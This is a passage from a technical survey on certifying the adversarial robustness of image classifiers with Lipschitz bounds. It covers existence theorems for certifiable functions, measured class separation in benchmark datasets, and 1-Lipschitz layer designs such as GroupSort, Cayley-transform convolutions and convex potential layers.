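An engineer who has yet to train a network can choose how its scores vary between inputs as well as which classes it predicts. Leino and colleagues proved that this freedom is enough, in principle, to make local constants unnecessary. They state the theorem for two classes. Let the sign of f give the prediction, and let S be a finite set of inputs that the local constants of f certify at radius ε:

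|f(x)| > ε · K(x, ε) for every x in S.

Then some other function g gives the same predictions as f on S, and its global constant K_g certifies all of them at the same radius:

|g(x)| > ε · K_g for every x in S.

The theorem establishes only that g exists. Away from S, g may predict differently from f, and it need not be a neural network.

### The proof

The proof constructs g from the points in S and their predicted classes. It starts by showing that points of S with different predictions lie more than 2ε apart. Suppose two such points, x₁ and x₂, were at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint would then lie within ε of both. Since f is locally robust at x₁ and x₂, it would have to give the midpoint both of their classes, which is impossible because f predicts only one class for each point.

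Next, assign every point of the input space to the nearest member of S. This divides the space into cells, one for each member. The walls between cells whose members have different predictions form a boundary B, which is the decision boundary of a nearest-neighbour classifier. (If all members have the same prediction, there is no such wall, and a constant function can serve as g.) Let d(x) be the distance from x to the closest point of B, and define

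g(x) = d(x)/ε where the nearest member of S is positive, and −d(x)/ε where it is negative.

This function is the signed distance to the boundary multiplied by 1/ε, and its sign gives the class.

The global constant of g is at most 1/ε. Let u and v be any two points. If they are on the same side of B, a path from u to the boundary can go through v, so d(u) ≤ ‖u − v‖ + d(v). The same holds with u and v exchanged, so the two distances differ by at most ‖u − v‖. If u and v are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses B at some point c. Then d(u) ≤ ‖u − c‖ and d(v) ≤ ‖v − c‖, so the signed distance changes by d(u) + d(v) ≤ ‖u − v‖. Dividing by ε gives the bound in both cases.

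The last step is to show that |g| exceeds 1 on S. Any point b of B is equally far from two members p and q with different predictions, and no other member is closer to b. By the triangle inequality, the distances from b to p and q add up to at least the distance from p to q, which is more than 2ε. So b is more than ε from p and q, and therefore from every member of S. It follows that d(x) > ε and |g(x)| > 1 for every x in S. Since ε · K_g is at most 1, the global certificate succeeds.

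The published appendix has ε instead of 2ε in this last step. That would put the boundary only ε/2 from the points, which is too close. The midpoint argument gives 2ε, so the theorem is correct.

The proof uses the local constants only to conclude that f is robust at the points in S. Any other sound certifier could replace them, even a complete one that takes exponential time. The only properties of distance the proof uses are the existence of midpoints and the triangle inequality, so it also holds when distance is the largest change to any pixel.

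The one-dimensional example from the background section, f(x) = 2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 5 · ReLU(x − 3), illustrates the construction. At the points −5, 0 and 5, the scores are −3, 2 and −3, and the local constants for radius 0.7 are 1, 1 and 4, so the local certificate succeeds at all three points. The global constant of f is 4, so the global certificate requires a score above 2.8 in absolute value and fails at 0, where the score is 2. The nearest-neighbour boundary lies halfway between neighbouring points, at −2.5 and 2.5, which gives g(x) = (2.5 − |x|)/0.7. The global constant of g is 1/0.7, and it certifies all three points at any radius below 2.5.

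No certifier could achieve that radius for f, because its boundary is 2 away from the point 0 and 0.75 from the point 5. The construction gains the extra distance by moving the boundary, so f and g differ in sign at some other points. At x = 3, for example, f is at its peak of 5 and g is negative.

### Several classes

Leino and colleagues extend the construction by giving g one logit per class. At each x, the logit for the class of the nearest member of S is d(x)/ε, where d(x) is now the distance to the closest wall between any two classes. All other logits are zero. The margin at every point in S is then greater than 1. By the same reasoning as before, the difference between any two logits has a global constant of at most 1/ε, so every point in S has a certified radius of more than ε.

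This requires the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two logits. The simpler formula, margin / (√2 · K), would make the certified radius smaller than necessary by a factor of √2, because every other logit of g stays at zero until the top logit has also fallen to zero.

### Keeping the whole decision boundary

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proved a stronger result that leaves the decision boundary unchanged. A classifier's robustness at a point depends only on its predictions, but a Lipschitz certificate also depends on the scores behind them, so one can keep every prediction and replace the scores with ones that are easier to certify.

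In the one-dimensional example, f crosses zero at −2 and 4.25. The function

g(x) = min(x + 2, 4.25 − x)

crosses zero at the same places and has the same sign as f everywhere. Its slope is 1 or −1, so its global constant is 1. At x = 0 it equals 2 and certifies a radius of 2, the exact distance to the boundary. The true global constant of f certifies only 0.5 there. At x = 2.9, g certifies 1.35, which is again exact, whereas the best local certificate for f gives about 1.2. A global constant for the right function can thus certify more than a local constant for the wrong one.

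The same construction works for any number of classes. The predicted class gets the logit d(x), the distance from x to the decision boundary, and every other class gets zero. The difference between any two logits has Lipschitz constant 1 and the margin is d(x), so the certificate succeeds at radius ε exactly when the boundary is at least ε away. In Leino's terms, Lipschitz certification is complete on the class of all functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, meaning that every decision boundary such a function can have belongs to at least one function whose certified points are exactly its robust points.

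This result improves on the 2021 theorem by covering every input instead of a finite set, preserving every prediction, and using the same function for every radius. It doesn't contradict the proofs that verification is hard, because the new logits depend on d(x), and computing d(x) for a given network is that same hard problem. The result depends on allowing all Lipschitz functions, since a piecewise linear network generally cannot reproduce the distance exactly.

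Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, reached similar conclusions about functions with Lipschitz constant 1. Dividing a network's output by its Lipschitz constant gives such a function without changing any predictions, so the restriction rules out no decision boundary. To confirm this, they replaced the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with random ones and trained a 1-Lipschitz network, which learned 99.96% of them.

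Rescaling alone, however, leaves the certified radius unchanged. If f has constant 1 and is zero at a boundary point b, then |f(x)| ≤ ‖x − b‖, so no score can exceed the distance to the boundary. The signed distance function attains this limit everywhere. It also gives the shortest attack, since moving from x by −f(x) times the gradient leads straight to the nearest boundary point. Béthune and colleagues add that nobody can construct this function for the most accurate possible classifier, because that classifier's boundary is unknown.

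### How far apart the classes lie

The midpoint argument also shows that if two images of different classes are within 2ε of each other, no classifier can be both correct and robust at radius ε on both, whichever certifier is used. Conversely, if all differently labelled images in a finite dataset are more than 2ε apart, constructing g from the true labels certifies them all, which gives perfect certified accuracy on that dataset.

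Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this separation in four image datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. Each distance in the table is the largest difference in any pixel value between two images. The last column gives half the smaller of the two separations, and the theorem allows certification at any radius below it.

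| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training image of different classes | Half the separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The limit is 1.5 times the usual attack radius for SVHN and more than 3 times for the other datasets. Yang and colleagues first set aside a few faulty images. One SVHN image appears twice with different labels, and another is clearly mislabelled. Restricted ImageNet contains three images that are each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. No classifier can get both copies of such an image right, but these images are too rare to affect accuracy noticeably.

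These figures don't establish whether the classes are far enough apart in Euclidean distance. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.212 in one value are at least 0.212 apart in Euclidean distance, but the conventional radius of 36/255 requires a separation of twice that radius, about 0.28. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a method that applies directly. For two classes, it links each image to every image of the other class within 2ε. A classifier must fail on at least one image in each linked pair, so the smallest possible number of errors is the largest number of linked pairs that have no image in common.

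Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, extended the method to several classes and applied it to the full training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the smallest possible error was 0 even at a Euclidean radius of 2.0, about 14 times the conventional radius. The best certified model on a public leaderboard had an error of 80% at that radius and 60% at a radius of 1.0. On MNIST, the smallest possible error was also 0 at a radius of 1.52, where the best model had an error of 27%.

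Separation therefore does not limit certified accuracy on these benchmarks. However, the comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because it sets the smallest possible error on training images, whose labels are known, against leaderboard errors on new images.

### A classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues also proved that classes at least 2r apart admit an accurate classifier that is robust at radius r, and they describe the function behind it as locally Lipschitz. For two classes, up to a constant factor, it is

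h(x) = ½ · (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class).

At a positive example, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so h(x) is at least r. At a negative example, h(x) is at most −r.

Their theorem states the Lipschitz property only for balls of radius r around the data, but the function has it everywhere. The proof uses the triangle inequality, by which the distance from u to a class is at most ‖u − v‖ plus the distance from v to that class, however far apart u and v are. Each of the two distances therefore changes by at most ‖u − v‖, and so does half their difference. The global constant of h is thus at most 1, and that constant certifies a radius of r at every example.

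Leino and colleagues cite this theorem as a reason to expect local bounds to have an advantage, since it shows that local smoothness is sufficient. But the function behind the theorem has a global Lipschitz bound. Combined with the midpoint argument, it also gives a shorter proof of Leino and colleagues' theorem. If the positive and negative members of S are the two classes, h certifies all of them without cells or walls. The signed distance function still certifies more at points outside S. With the points −5, 0 and 5 from the earlier example, h(6) = −2.5, although the boundary is 3.5 away.

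The version for several classes computes the distance from x to each class and predicts the nearest class. Each distance again has a global Lipschitz constant of 1.

Such a classifier needs no training, and its constant is known. It stores all the labelled examples and finds the one in each class nearest to the input. It is often inaccurate on new inputs, because the training photograph closest to a new one in pixel values often shows a different kind of object.

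### Inputs outside the set

The theorem allows S to contain the test images, but an engineer does not have their labels during training. To check that existing network designs can be both accurate and robust, Yang and colleagues trained standard networks with the test images included. On CIFAR-10, one of these networks correctly classified 99.99% of test images under an attack that could change any pixel value by up to 0.031. Another network of the same design, trained with ordinary adversarial training, withstood the attack on about 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. These figures measure robustness under attack, which is a weaker property than certified robustness.

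Prach and Lampert (2024) proved in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that such a gap can be unavoidable. In their example, each input has d numbers. The first d − 1 are each 1 or −1 at random, and a fixed but arbitrary rule determines the label from them. The last number is tiny and has the same sign as the label. A classifier that uses only the last number is always right, but an attacker can erase that number with a tiny perturbation. A classifier that instead applies the rule to the first d − 1 numbers is robust to any perturbation shorter than 1.

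Because the rule is arbitrary, examples give no information about combinations that have not appeared. There are 2^(d−1) combinations. If the training set contains only a small fraction of them, no learning method can do much better than guess on the rest once an attacker has erased the last number. Inputs with different labels are more than 2 apart, so the theorem's g exists and certifies every input at radius 1, but finding it takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with d.

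Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same structure in the real photographs of CIFAR-10. They ranked directions in the space of images by how much the images vary along them, then removed the 512 directions with the most variation. Only about 2% of the total variation remained, yet a standard network trained on what was left classified about 85% of test images correctly. A small perturbation can erase such faint signals, so a robust classifier cannot rely on them.

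They also trained 1-Lipschitz networks of two designs for 3,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, without the usual random changes to the images. Both designs certified nearly all training images at the conventional radius, and one did so even at a radius of 1. Certified accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius. With computation held fixed, each doubling of the training set raised certified test accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

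These experiments separate two possible explanations for low certified accuracy, which are limited flexibility and poor generalization. Networks with a global constant of 1 were flexible enough to certify the training set, as expected from the theorem, but they failed on new images. A local bound adds no information about new images, although it could still affect which function training finds.

### From a function to a network

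The theorem also does not establish whether a network of a given design can represent g. The evidence is encouraging when the boundary is known. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on the true signed distance to a Koch snowflake, and it reproduced the figure's almost fractal outline. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) applies the idea to curves and surfaces given as points or triangles. Its networks cannot overestimate the distance to the shape at any stage of training, because their design keeps them 1-Lipschitz.

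Whether training finds g is a separate matter. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) analyses a loss that, for an input x with label y equal to 1 or −1, is

λ · max(0, m − y · f(x)) − y · f(x).

The last term rewards larger scores with the correct sign, and the first adds a penalty when the score falls short of a margin m. Among functions with constant 1, the one with the lowest average loss approximates the signed distance function if the examples on the two sides come from suitable distributions. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach that function. In image classification, the boundary is also unknown, and the labels constrain it only at scattered points. Leino and colleagues warn that the networks their theorem allows may be hard to obtain by training.

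They add that the computed bound may be too loose even when the true constant would suffice. The one-dimensional g illustrates this. A network with three ReLU units, like the one for f, can represent it exactly:

g(x) = 2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1.125).

The first layer's weights have length √3 and the output layer's have length √6, so the layer-wise bound is √18, or about 4.2, although the true constant is 1. At x = 0 this bound certifies a radius of 0.47, which is about twice the 0.22 that the layer-wise bound gave for f, but less than a quarter of the radius of 2 that the true constant of g certifies.

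## Architectures whose global constant can be bounded tightly

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster et al., 2018) argues that a gap between the layer-wise bound and the true constant is unavoidable in ReLU networks, even when they represent a function as simple as the absolute value.

### The absolute value in a ReLU network

A ReLU network can compute the absolute value as

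|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer has weights (1, −1) and the output layer has weights (1, 1). Both vectors have length √2, so the layer-wise bound is √2 · √2 = 2. The true constant is 1, because only one of the two units is active at a time. The bound is also 2 if we measure changes by the largest change in any entry, because the first layer then has norm 1 and the output layer has norm 2.

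For this second way of measuring distance, Huster and colleagues proved that no other chain of linear layers and ReLUs does better. Their proof uses a quantity they call intrinsic variability, which is the total amount by which a function's slope changes along a line, plus the absolute values of the slope at the two far ends. The input x has a constant slope of 1, so its intrinsic variability is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A ReLU never increases this quantity, and a linear layer multiplies it by at most the layer's norm, so a network with layer-wise bound k can reach at most 2k. The slope of |x| changes by 2 and has size 1 at both ends, which gives 4, so the layer-wise bound must be at least 2, however deep the network is. For a zigzag that switches n times between slopes of 1 and −1, the bound must be at least n + 1, although the true constant is still 1.

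The paper also extends this limit to Euclidean distance, but that step assumes that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its norm for the largest-entry distance, which is false in general. For example, the matrix with a single column (1, 1) has a spectral norm of √2 but a norm of 1 for the largest-entry distance. The Euclidean case needs a different argument, given below.

Huster and colleagues also looked for the effect in practice by training a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST, with a penalty on the product of the two layers' norms. A moderate penalty increased the radii they could certify, but a heavier one reduced accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. Adding layers helped only slightly in Euclidean distance, and with the largest-entry distance the deeper networks were hard to train. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones,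 so the networks were underfitting. Much larger certified radii were possible on this data, since by their measurements 95% of MNIST images are at least 4.06 away from the nearest image of another class.

Bounding two consecutive layers jointly with a semidefinite program gives the exact Lipschitz constant for |x| and gave better certificates on MNIST. But the joint bound can be arbitrarily loose for functions that oscillate. Huster and colleagues concluded that the field needed a family of networks that can represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound.

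### Preserving the length of the gradient

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proposed such a family. They observed that if every layer of a network has norm at most 1, backpropagation can shorten the gradient but cannot lengthen it as it multiplies by each layer's derivatives in turn, starting at the output. A signed distance function has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, so a network that represents one under this constraint cannot shorten the gradient at any layer. An inactive ReLU does shorten the gradient, by multiplying part of it by zero.

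Anil and colleagues proved that a ReLU network whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 can have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere only if the network is linear. The same holds for any activation that acts on each number separately, never decreases and never has a slope above 1. To see why, let the output layer have weights wᵢ and let dᵢ, between 0 and 1, be the slopes of the activations just before it. The gradient can have length 1 only if the sum of wᵢ²dᵢ² equals the sum of wᵢ². Every unit with a nonzero weight must then have slope 1 almost everywhere, so it only adds a constant to its input. The last two linear layers therefore merge into one, and the same argument applies to the layer before. Since |x| has slope 1 or −1 and is not linear, no such network can compute it exactly. The theorem does not establish how closely a deep ReLU network can approximate it.

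A companion theorem shows that if a network with spectral norms of at most 1 has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. Requiring orthogonal layers therefore doesn't exclude any functions in this setting, and the remaining problem is to find an activation that preserves the gradient's length.

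Anil and colleagues' activation, GroupSort, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. For any given input, this only rearranges the values, so its derivative is a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. With groups of two, GroupSort is MaxMin, which replaces each pair with its maximum and minimum.

A network with two MaxMin units computes the absolute value in three steps:

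1. The first layer multiplies x by (1/√2, −1/√2), which gives (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. MaxMin puts the larger value first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The output layer multiplies by (1/√2, −1/√2) and adds, which gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

Both weight vectors have length 1, so the layer-wise bound is 1, which is the true constant. With a sign change and two shifts, the same network computes the previous section's g(x) = min(x + 2, 4.25 − x) = 3.125 − |x − 1.125|. At x = 0, its layer-wise bound certifies the full distance of 2 to the boundary, whereas the bound for the ReLU network that computes the same function certifies 0.47.

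MaxMin's advantage over ReLU is also large in high dimensions. Anil and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a cone with slope 1 and scored them so that a perfect cone gets 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.51 and MaxMin networks 0.87. With 512 inputs and seven layers, the scores were 0.49 and 0.88. Networks that sort the whole layer at once scored 1.00 in every setting, but Anil and colleagues found them often harder to train.

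They also trained MNIST classifiers with orthonormal weights and a layer-wise bound of 10. On the training images, the steepest slope of the ReLU network was closer to 8 than to 10, while that of the GroupSort network came much closer to 10. Up to about 10% of the units in their constrained ReLU networks were active on every training image and so acted linearly on that data. Even for the ReLU network, the gap between the bound and the steepest slope is far smaller than the factor of roughly 40 that Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated for an unregularized network. Orthonormal weights thus remove most of the looseness in the bound, and GroupSort removes much of what remains.

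### What sorting networks can approximate

Anil and colleagues proved that 1-Lipschitz MaxMin networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function to any accuracy on any closed and bounded set of inputs. For Euclidean distance between inputs, the theorem requires the longest row of the first weight matrix to have length 1 and the largest row sum of absolute values in every later matrix to be 1.

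The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others if it meets two conditions. First, it must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Second, for any two points and any two values no farther apart than the points, it must contain a function that takes those values at those points. Running two networks side by side and applying MaxMin to their outputs satisfies the first condition, and a linear function satisfies the second.

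Most certified networks use other norms. If every layer has spectral norm at most 1, the proof fails because it places two networks side by side, and stacking two matrices of norm 1 can produce a matrix of norm √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether networks with this constraint can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, though in practice they had found none that such networks failed to approximate. The original theorem is also limited to networks with one output, while a ten-class classifier has ten logits. Anil and colleagues extended it to several outputs only for the largest-entry distance, and Brau and colleagues still describe the general case as unknown in 2026.

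*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), which proposes an alternative to MaxMin, reports that in practice 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting their training data than generalizing from it. But Prach and Lampert certified nearly all the training images after long training runs, so at least part of the underfitting comes from training time and training data.

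### Three ways to impose the constraint

The oldest way to keep weight matrices close to orthogonal is a penalty. Parseval networks (2017) add to the training loss a term proportional to the squared size of WᵀW − I, which is zero when the columns of W are orthonormal. At each training step, this term moves every singular value σ towards 1 by adding βσ(1 − σ²), where β sets the strength. With β = 0.5, this is one step of Björck's algorithm, a standard method for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix, and three steps take a singular value from 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98. But Anil and colleagues note that Parseval networks typically use values such as 0.0003, for which one step takes 0.5 only to 0.5001. The gradient of the classification loss can easily outweigh such a small correction. The penalty alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the weights will be close to orthogonal, and a certifier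 must still bound each layer's norm after training.

A parameterization guarantees that a weight matrix W has norm at most 1 at every training step. The engineer stores an unconstrained matrix θ and computes W = Φ(θ), where Φ produces only matrices that satisfy this bound. Gradient descent adjusts θ in the usual way. Evaluating Φ adds work to each step, but after training one can usually compute W once and store it.

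The simplest such map, spectral normalization, divides a matrix by its largest singular value. The other singular values are usually below 1, so the gradient still shrinks. Anil and colleagues measured the effect by training small networks to separate MNIST digits from the output of an image generator. They scored each network by the difference between its average outputs on the two sets. A higher score means that the network's slope is closer to the maximum allowed.

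| Activation | Spectral normalization | Björck's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 |

Changing either the weights or the activation helps by about the same amount, and changing both more than doubles the score.

The third way is to constrain the optimizer. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices of their size. An ordinary gradient step leaves this surface, so manifold optimization removes the part of the gradient that points away from it and then moves the weights along the surface. The network contains only plain matrices, so it has no map to evaluate. Brau and colleagues know of no such method that works directly on convolution kernels. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the difficulty by replacing convolutions with shifts of the image.

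### The Cayley transform

The Cayley transform is one of the maps that turn free parameters into an orthogonal matrix. From any square matrix θ, one first computes A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The weight matrix is then

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The matrix Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ preserves length when A is skew-symmetric. For any vector v, Av is then at right angles to v, so by Pythagoras (I + A)v and (I − A)v both have squared length ‖v‖² + ‖Av‖². This means (I + A)v is never shorter than v, so the inverse exists. For any input u, setting v = (I + A)⁻¹u gives u = (I + A)v and Qu = (I − A)v, so u and Qu have equal lengths.

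In two dimensions, A contains a single free number t, and Q rotates the plane by 2 · arctan(t). Setting t = 1 gives a quarter turn, but no finite t gives a half turn. In general, Luo and colleagues point out that the transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue, which includes all reflections. The matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, also produces an orthogonal matrix from a skew-symmetric one. In two dimensions it rotates by the angle t, so it can produce a half turn, but it cannot produce reflections either.

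Convolutions are harder because a convolution applies the same small kernel at overlapping positions, so normalizing the kernel alone is not enough. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) has length 1 but turns a constant signal of 1 into a constant signal of √2. The full matrix for a convolution on a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels is 65,536 × 65,536, which is far too large to invert at every training step.

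*Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) solves this problem with the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution never mixes waves of different frequencies. It multiplies the 64 channel values at each of the 32 × 32 frequencies by a 64 × 64 complex matrix. The Fourier transform preserves length, apart from a fixed scale, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when each of these 1,024 matrices preserves length. The layer therefore transforms the kernel and the image, applies the Cayley transform to the kernel's matrix at each frequency, multiplies the image's channel values by the resulting matrices, and transforms the product back.

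The resulting kernel generally covers the whole image, so the layer still needs Fourier transforms after training. On CIFAR-10, networks with this layer reached an average accuracy of 75.33% and a certified accuracy of 59.16% at the conventional radius of 36/255. An earlier orthogonal convolution, BCOP, reached 75.11% and 58.29%.

### A residual layer with constant 1

A skip connection normally adds 1 to a block's bound. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, found a block for which the constant of the whole layer stays at 1. Their Convex Potential Layer (CPL) is

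x − h · Wᵀσ(Wx + b), with h = 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm and σ is an activation such as ReLU that never decreases and never has a slope above 1. The usual rule would give 1 + 2 = 3.

Meunier and colleagues derived the layer from the motion of a point downhill on a convex, or bowl-shaped, function. The term Wᵀσ(Wx + b) is the gradient of this function, and the layer takes one step against it. If the step is short enough, any two points end up no farther apart than they started.

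One can check this directly. Take two inputs that differ by e. Let a = We be the change in the activations' inputs and s the resulting change in their outputs. The squared distance between the two outputs of the layer is

‖e − hWᵀs‖² = ‖e‖² − 2h(a · s) + h²‖Wᵀs‖².

Each sᵢ has the same sign as aᵢ and is no larger in magnitude, so a · s is at least ‖s‖². (LipSDP relies on the same property of ReLUs.) The last term is at most h²‖W‖²‖s‖², which equals 2h‖s‖² for the chosen h. The last two terms therefore sum to at most zero, so the distance cannot grow.

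The same analysis explains the orthogonal layers. If a skew-symmetric matrix drives the motion instead of a negative gradient, the points rotate and the distances between them stay the same. The matrix exponential solves this motion exactly, and the Cayley transform approximates it in a single step that still preserves distance.

The residual layer is also exempt from the theorem against ReLU, which covers only chains in which every value passes through an activation between one matrix and the next. With one input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 · ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. With two inputs and W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), it computes MaxMin exactly.

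*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) uses this property to prove that networks of such residual ReLU layers can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set, if width and depth are unlimited. They can represent the piecewise linear ones exactly. The theorem requires only that the network as a whole be 1-Lipschitz and leaves the norm of the first linear map free, but a large norm there would make the layer-wise bound loose again. Engineers usually limit that map to norm 1 as well, and Murari and colleagues state that their theory does not cover such networks.

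Their second theorem removes this problem by placing constrained linear maps between the residual layers and explicitly limiting every part of the network, so the bound of 1 follows from the design. The width can stay fixed at the number of inputs plus three. As in Anil and colleagues' theorem, some constraints inside the network use norms other than the ordinary Euclidean norm. For networks with several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove only that their networks come arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function, and these networks need not be 1-Lipschitz themselves. Brau and colleagues cite the first theorem as evidence that a residual term is enough for full expressive power. That holds for the family in the theorem, but nobody has proved it for the residual networks that engineers normally train.

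### Other layers and their costs

Researchers have proposed many other layers with a constant of at most 1. The table lists the main convolutional ones, for c channels and a k × k kernel on an s × s image. The last two columns show how much computation is needed to process an input and how the extra computation on the weights in each training step grows.

| Layer | Construction | Work per input | Extra work on weights |
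|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | builds the kernel from 2k − 1 matrices that Björck's algorithm has made orthogonal | one convolution | c³ |
| SOC | exponential series of a skew-symmetric convolution | 5 convolutions in training, 12 afterwards | c² |
| Cayley | Cayley transform at each frequency | Fourier transforms | s²c³ |
| LOT | V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) at each frequency, for a free matrix V | Fourier transforms | s²c³ |
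| AOL | rescales the columns of a free matrix | one convolution | c³ |
| CPL | step down a convex function | two convolutions | s²c² |
| SLL | CPL with AOL's rescaling in place of the spectral norm | two convolutions | c³ |
| Sandwich | activation between two matrices taken from one Cayley transform | Fourier transforms | s²c³ |

AOL, introduced in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022), avoids both matrix inverses and iterative approximation. It divides column i of an unconstrained matrix P by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of PᵀP. The resulting matrix has spectral norm at most 1, which follows from the inequality 2|ab| ≤ a² + b². If the columns of P are orthogonal, the resulting matrix has orthonormal columns and preserves the length of its input. Prach and Lampert found that training drives the weights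 close to this state. SLL, introduced in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), came out of an attempt to derive AOL, CPL and the orthogonal layers from common principles.

Papers that introduce new layers usually report gains over older ones, but the gains are often small and the networks differ. *LOT* (2022) reports 62.14% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for its layer and 61.87% for SOC in the same 20-layer network. Adding residual connections raised LOT's accuracy to 63.54% and lowered SOC's slightly, to 61.76%. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023), which introduced Sandwich, reports that it was more accurate than AOL and orthogonal layers in every case. SLL did slightly better than Sandwich on CIFAR-10, but it used 41 million parameters and Sandwich used 3 million. *LipKernel* (2024) also ranks Sandwich above AOL and an orthogonal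 layer, with its own layer close behind Sandwich.

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, tested all the layers in the table except Sandwich with the same architecture, loss and optimizer, on four datasets and at network sizes from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. They fixed the training time at 2, 10 or 24 hours on one graphics processor, so networks with slower layers made fewer passes through the data. For each combination, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy at radius 36/255 on held-out training images.

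Their analysis shows that the layers differ greatly in the time and memory they need. SOC is the slowest after training, because it must evaluate its series again for each input. Cayley and LOT take a lot of time and memory to train on large images, because they handle a separate matrix for each frequency. On a 32 × 32 image with a 3 × 3 kernel, the matrices that Cayley stores during training take up roughly 170 times as much memory as the kernel. After training, AOL and BCOP run as fast as an ordinary convolution. CPL needs two convolutions but little extra computation on its weights, because it requires only a spectral norm. It usually computes this norm with the power method, which can produce false certificates if it stops too early.

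The residual layers achieved higher certified accuracy in the comparison. Brau and colleagues cite the comparison as evidence that the residual term in CPL and SLL improves performance, and Murari and colleagues cite it as evidence that layers based on downhill steps are efficient. Prach and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that CPL and SLL work better with MaxMin layers between them, although both already contain an activation. Brau and colleagues do not rank the layers overall because the best choice depends on the available memory and computing power, the architecture and the radius to be certified.

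### Tight bounds without special layers

In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) question whether tight bounds require such layers. They use the plain layer-wise bound and remove the features of ordinary networks that make it loose.

One such feature is the biases, the fixed numbers that a layer adds. The function sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero everywhere, but a bound computed from its weights alone is 2. LipSDP does not use biases either, so its bound cannot reflect the cancellation. Another feature is the scale of each unit. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function unchanged but can raise the bound. For a three-layer MNIST network, choosing the best scales lowered the layer-wise bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, Xu and Sivaranjani's semidefinite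 method, took almost five minutes to reach 17.88. Rescaling alone could therefore account for more than half of ECLipsE's improvement over the original layer-wise bound.

Kuang and colleagues replace each activation with the pair (cos z, sin z). The derivatives, −sin z and cos z, form a vector of length 1 for every z, so no unit can become inactive. Trigonometric identities make separate biases unnecessary, and the network learns the scales along with its weights. Training minimizes the loss while holding the layer-wise bound to a chosen value. For most of the bounds they tested, their networks reached a lower classification loss than networks with Sandwich, AOL, CPL or SLL layers. A lower loss at the same Lipschitz bound is encouraging but does not by itself imply higher certified accuracy, which depends on how many margins exceed the required size.

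### Why attention has no global constant

All these layers replace parts of fully connected or convolutional networks. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, pose a different problem because their central operation, dot-product attention, has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Dot-product attention takes a sequence of vectors called tokens, and each output is a weighted average of them. The weights depend on the dot products between tokens, so the input determines both the values and the weights that multiply them.

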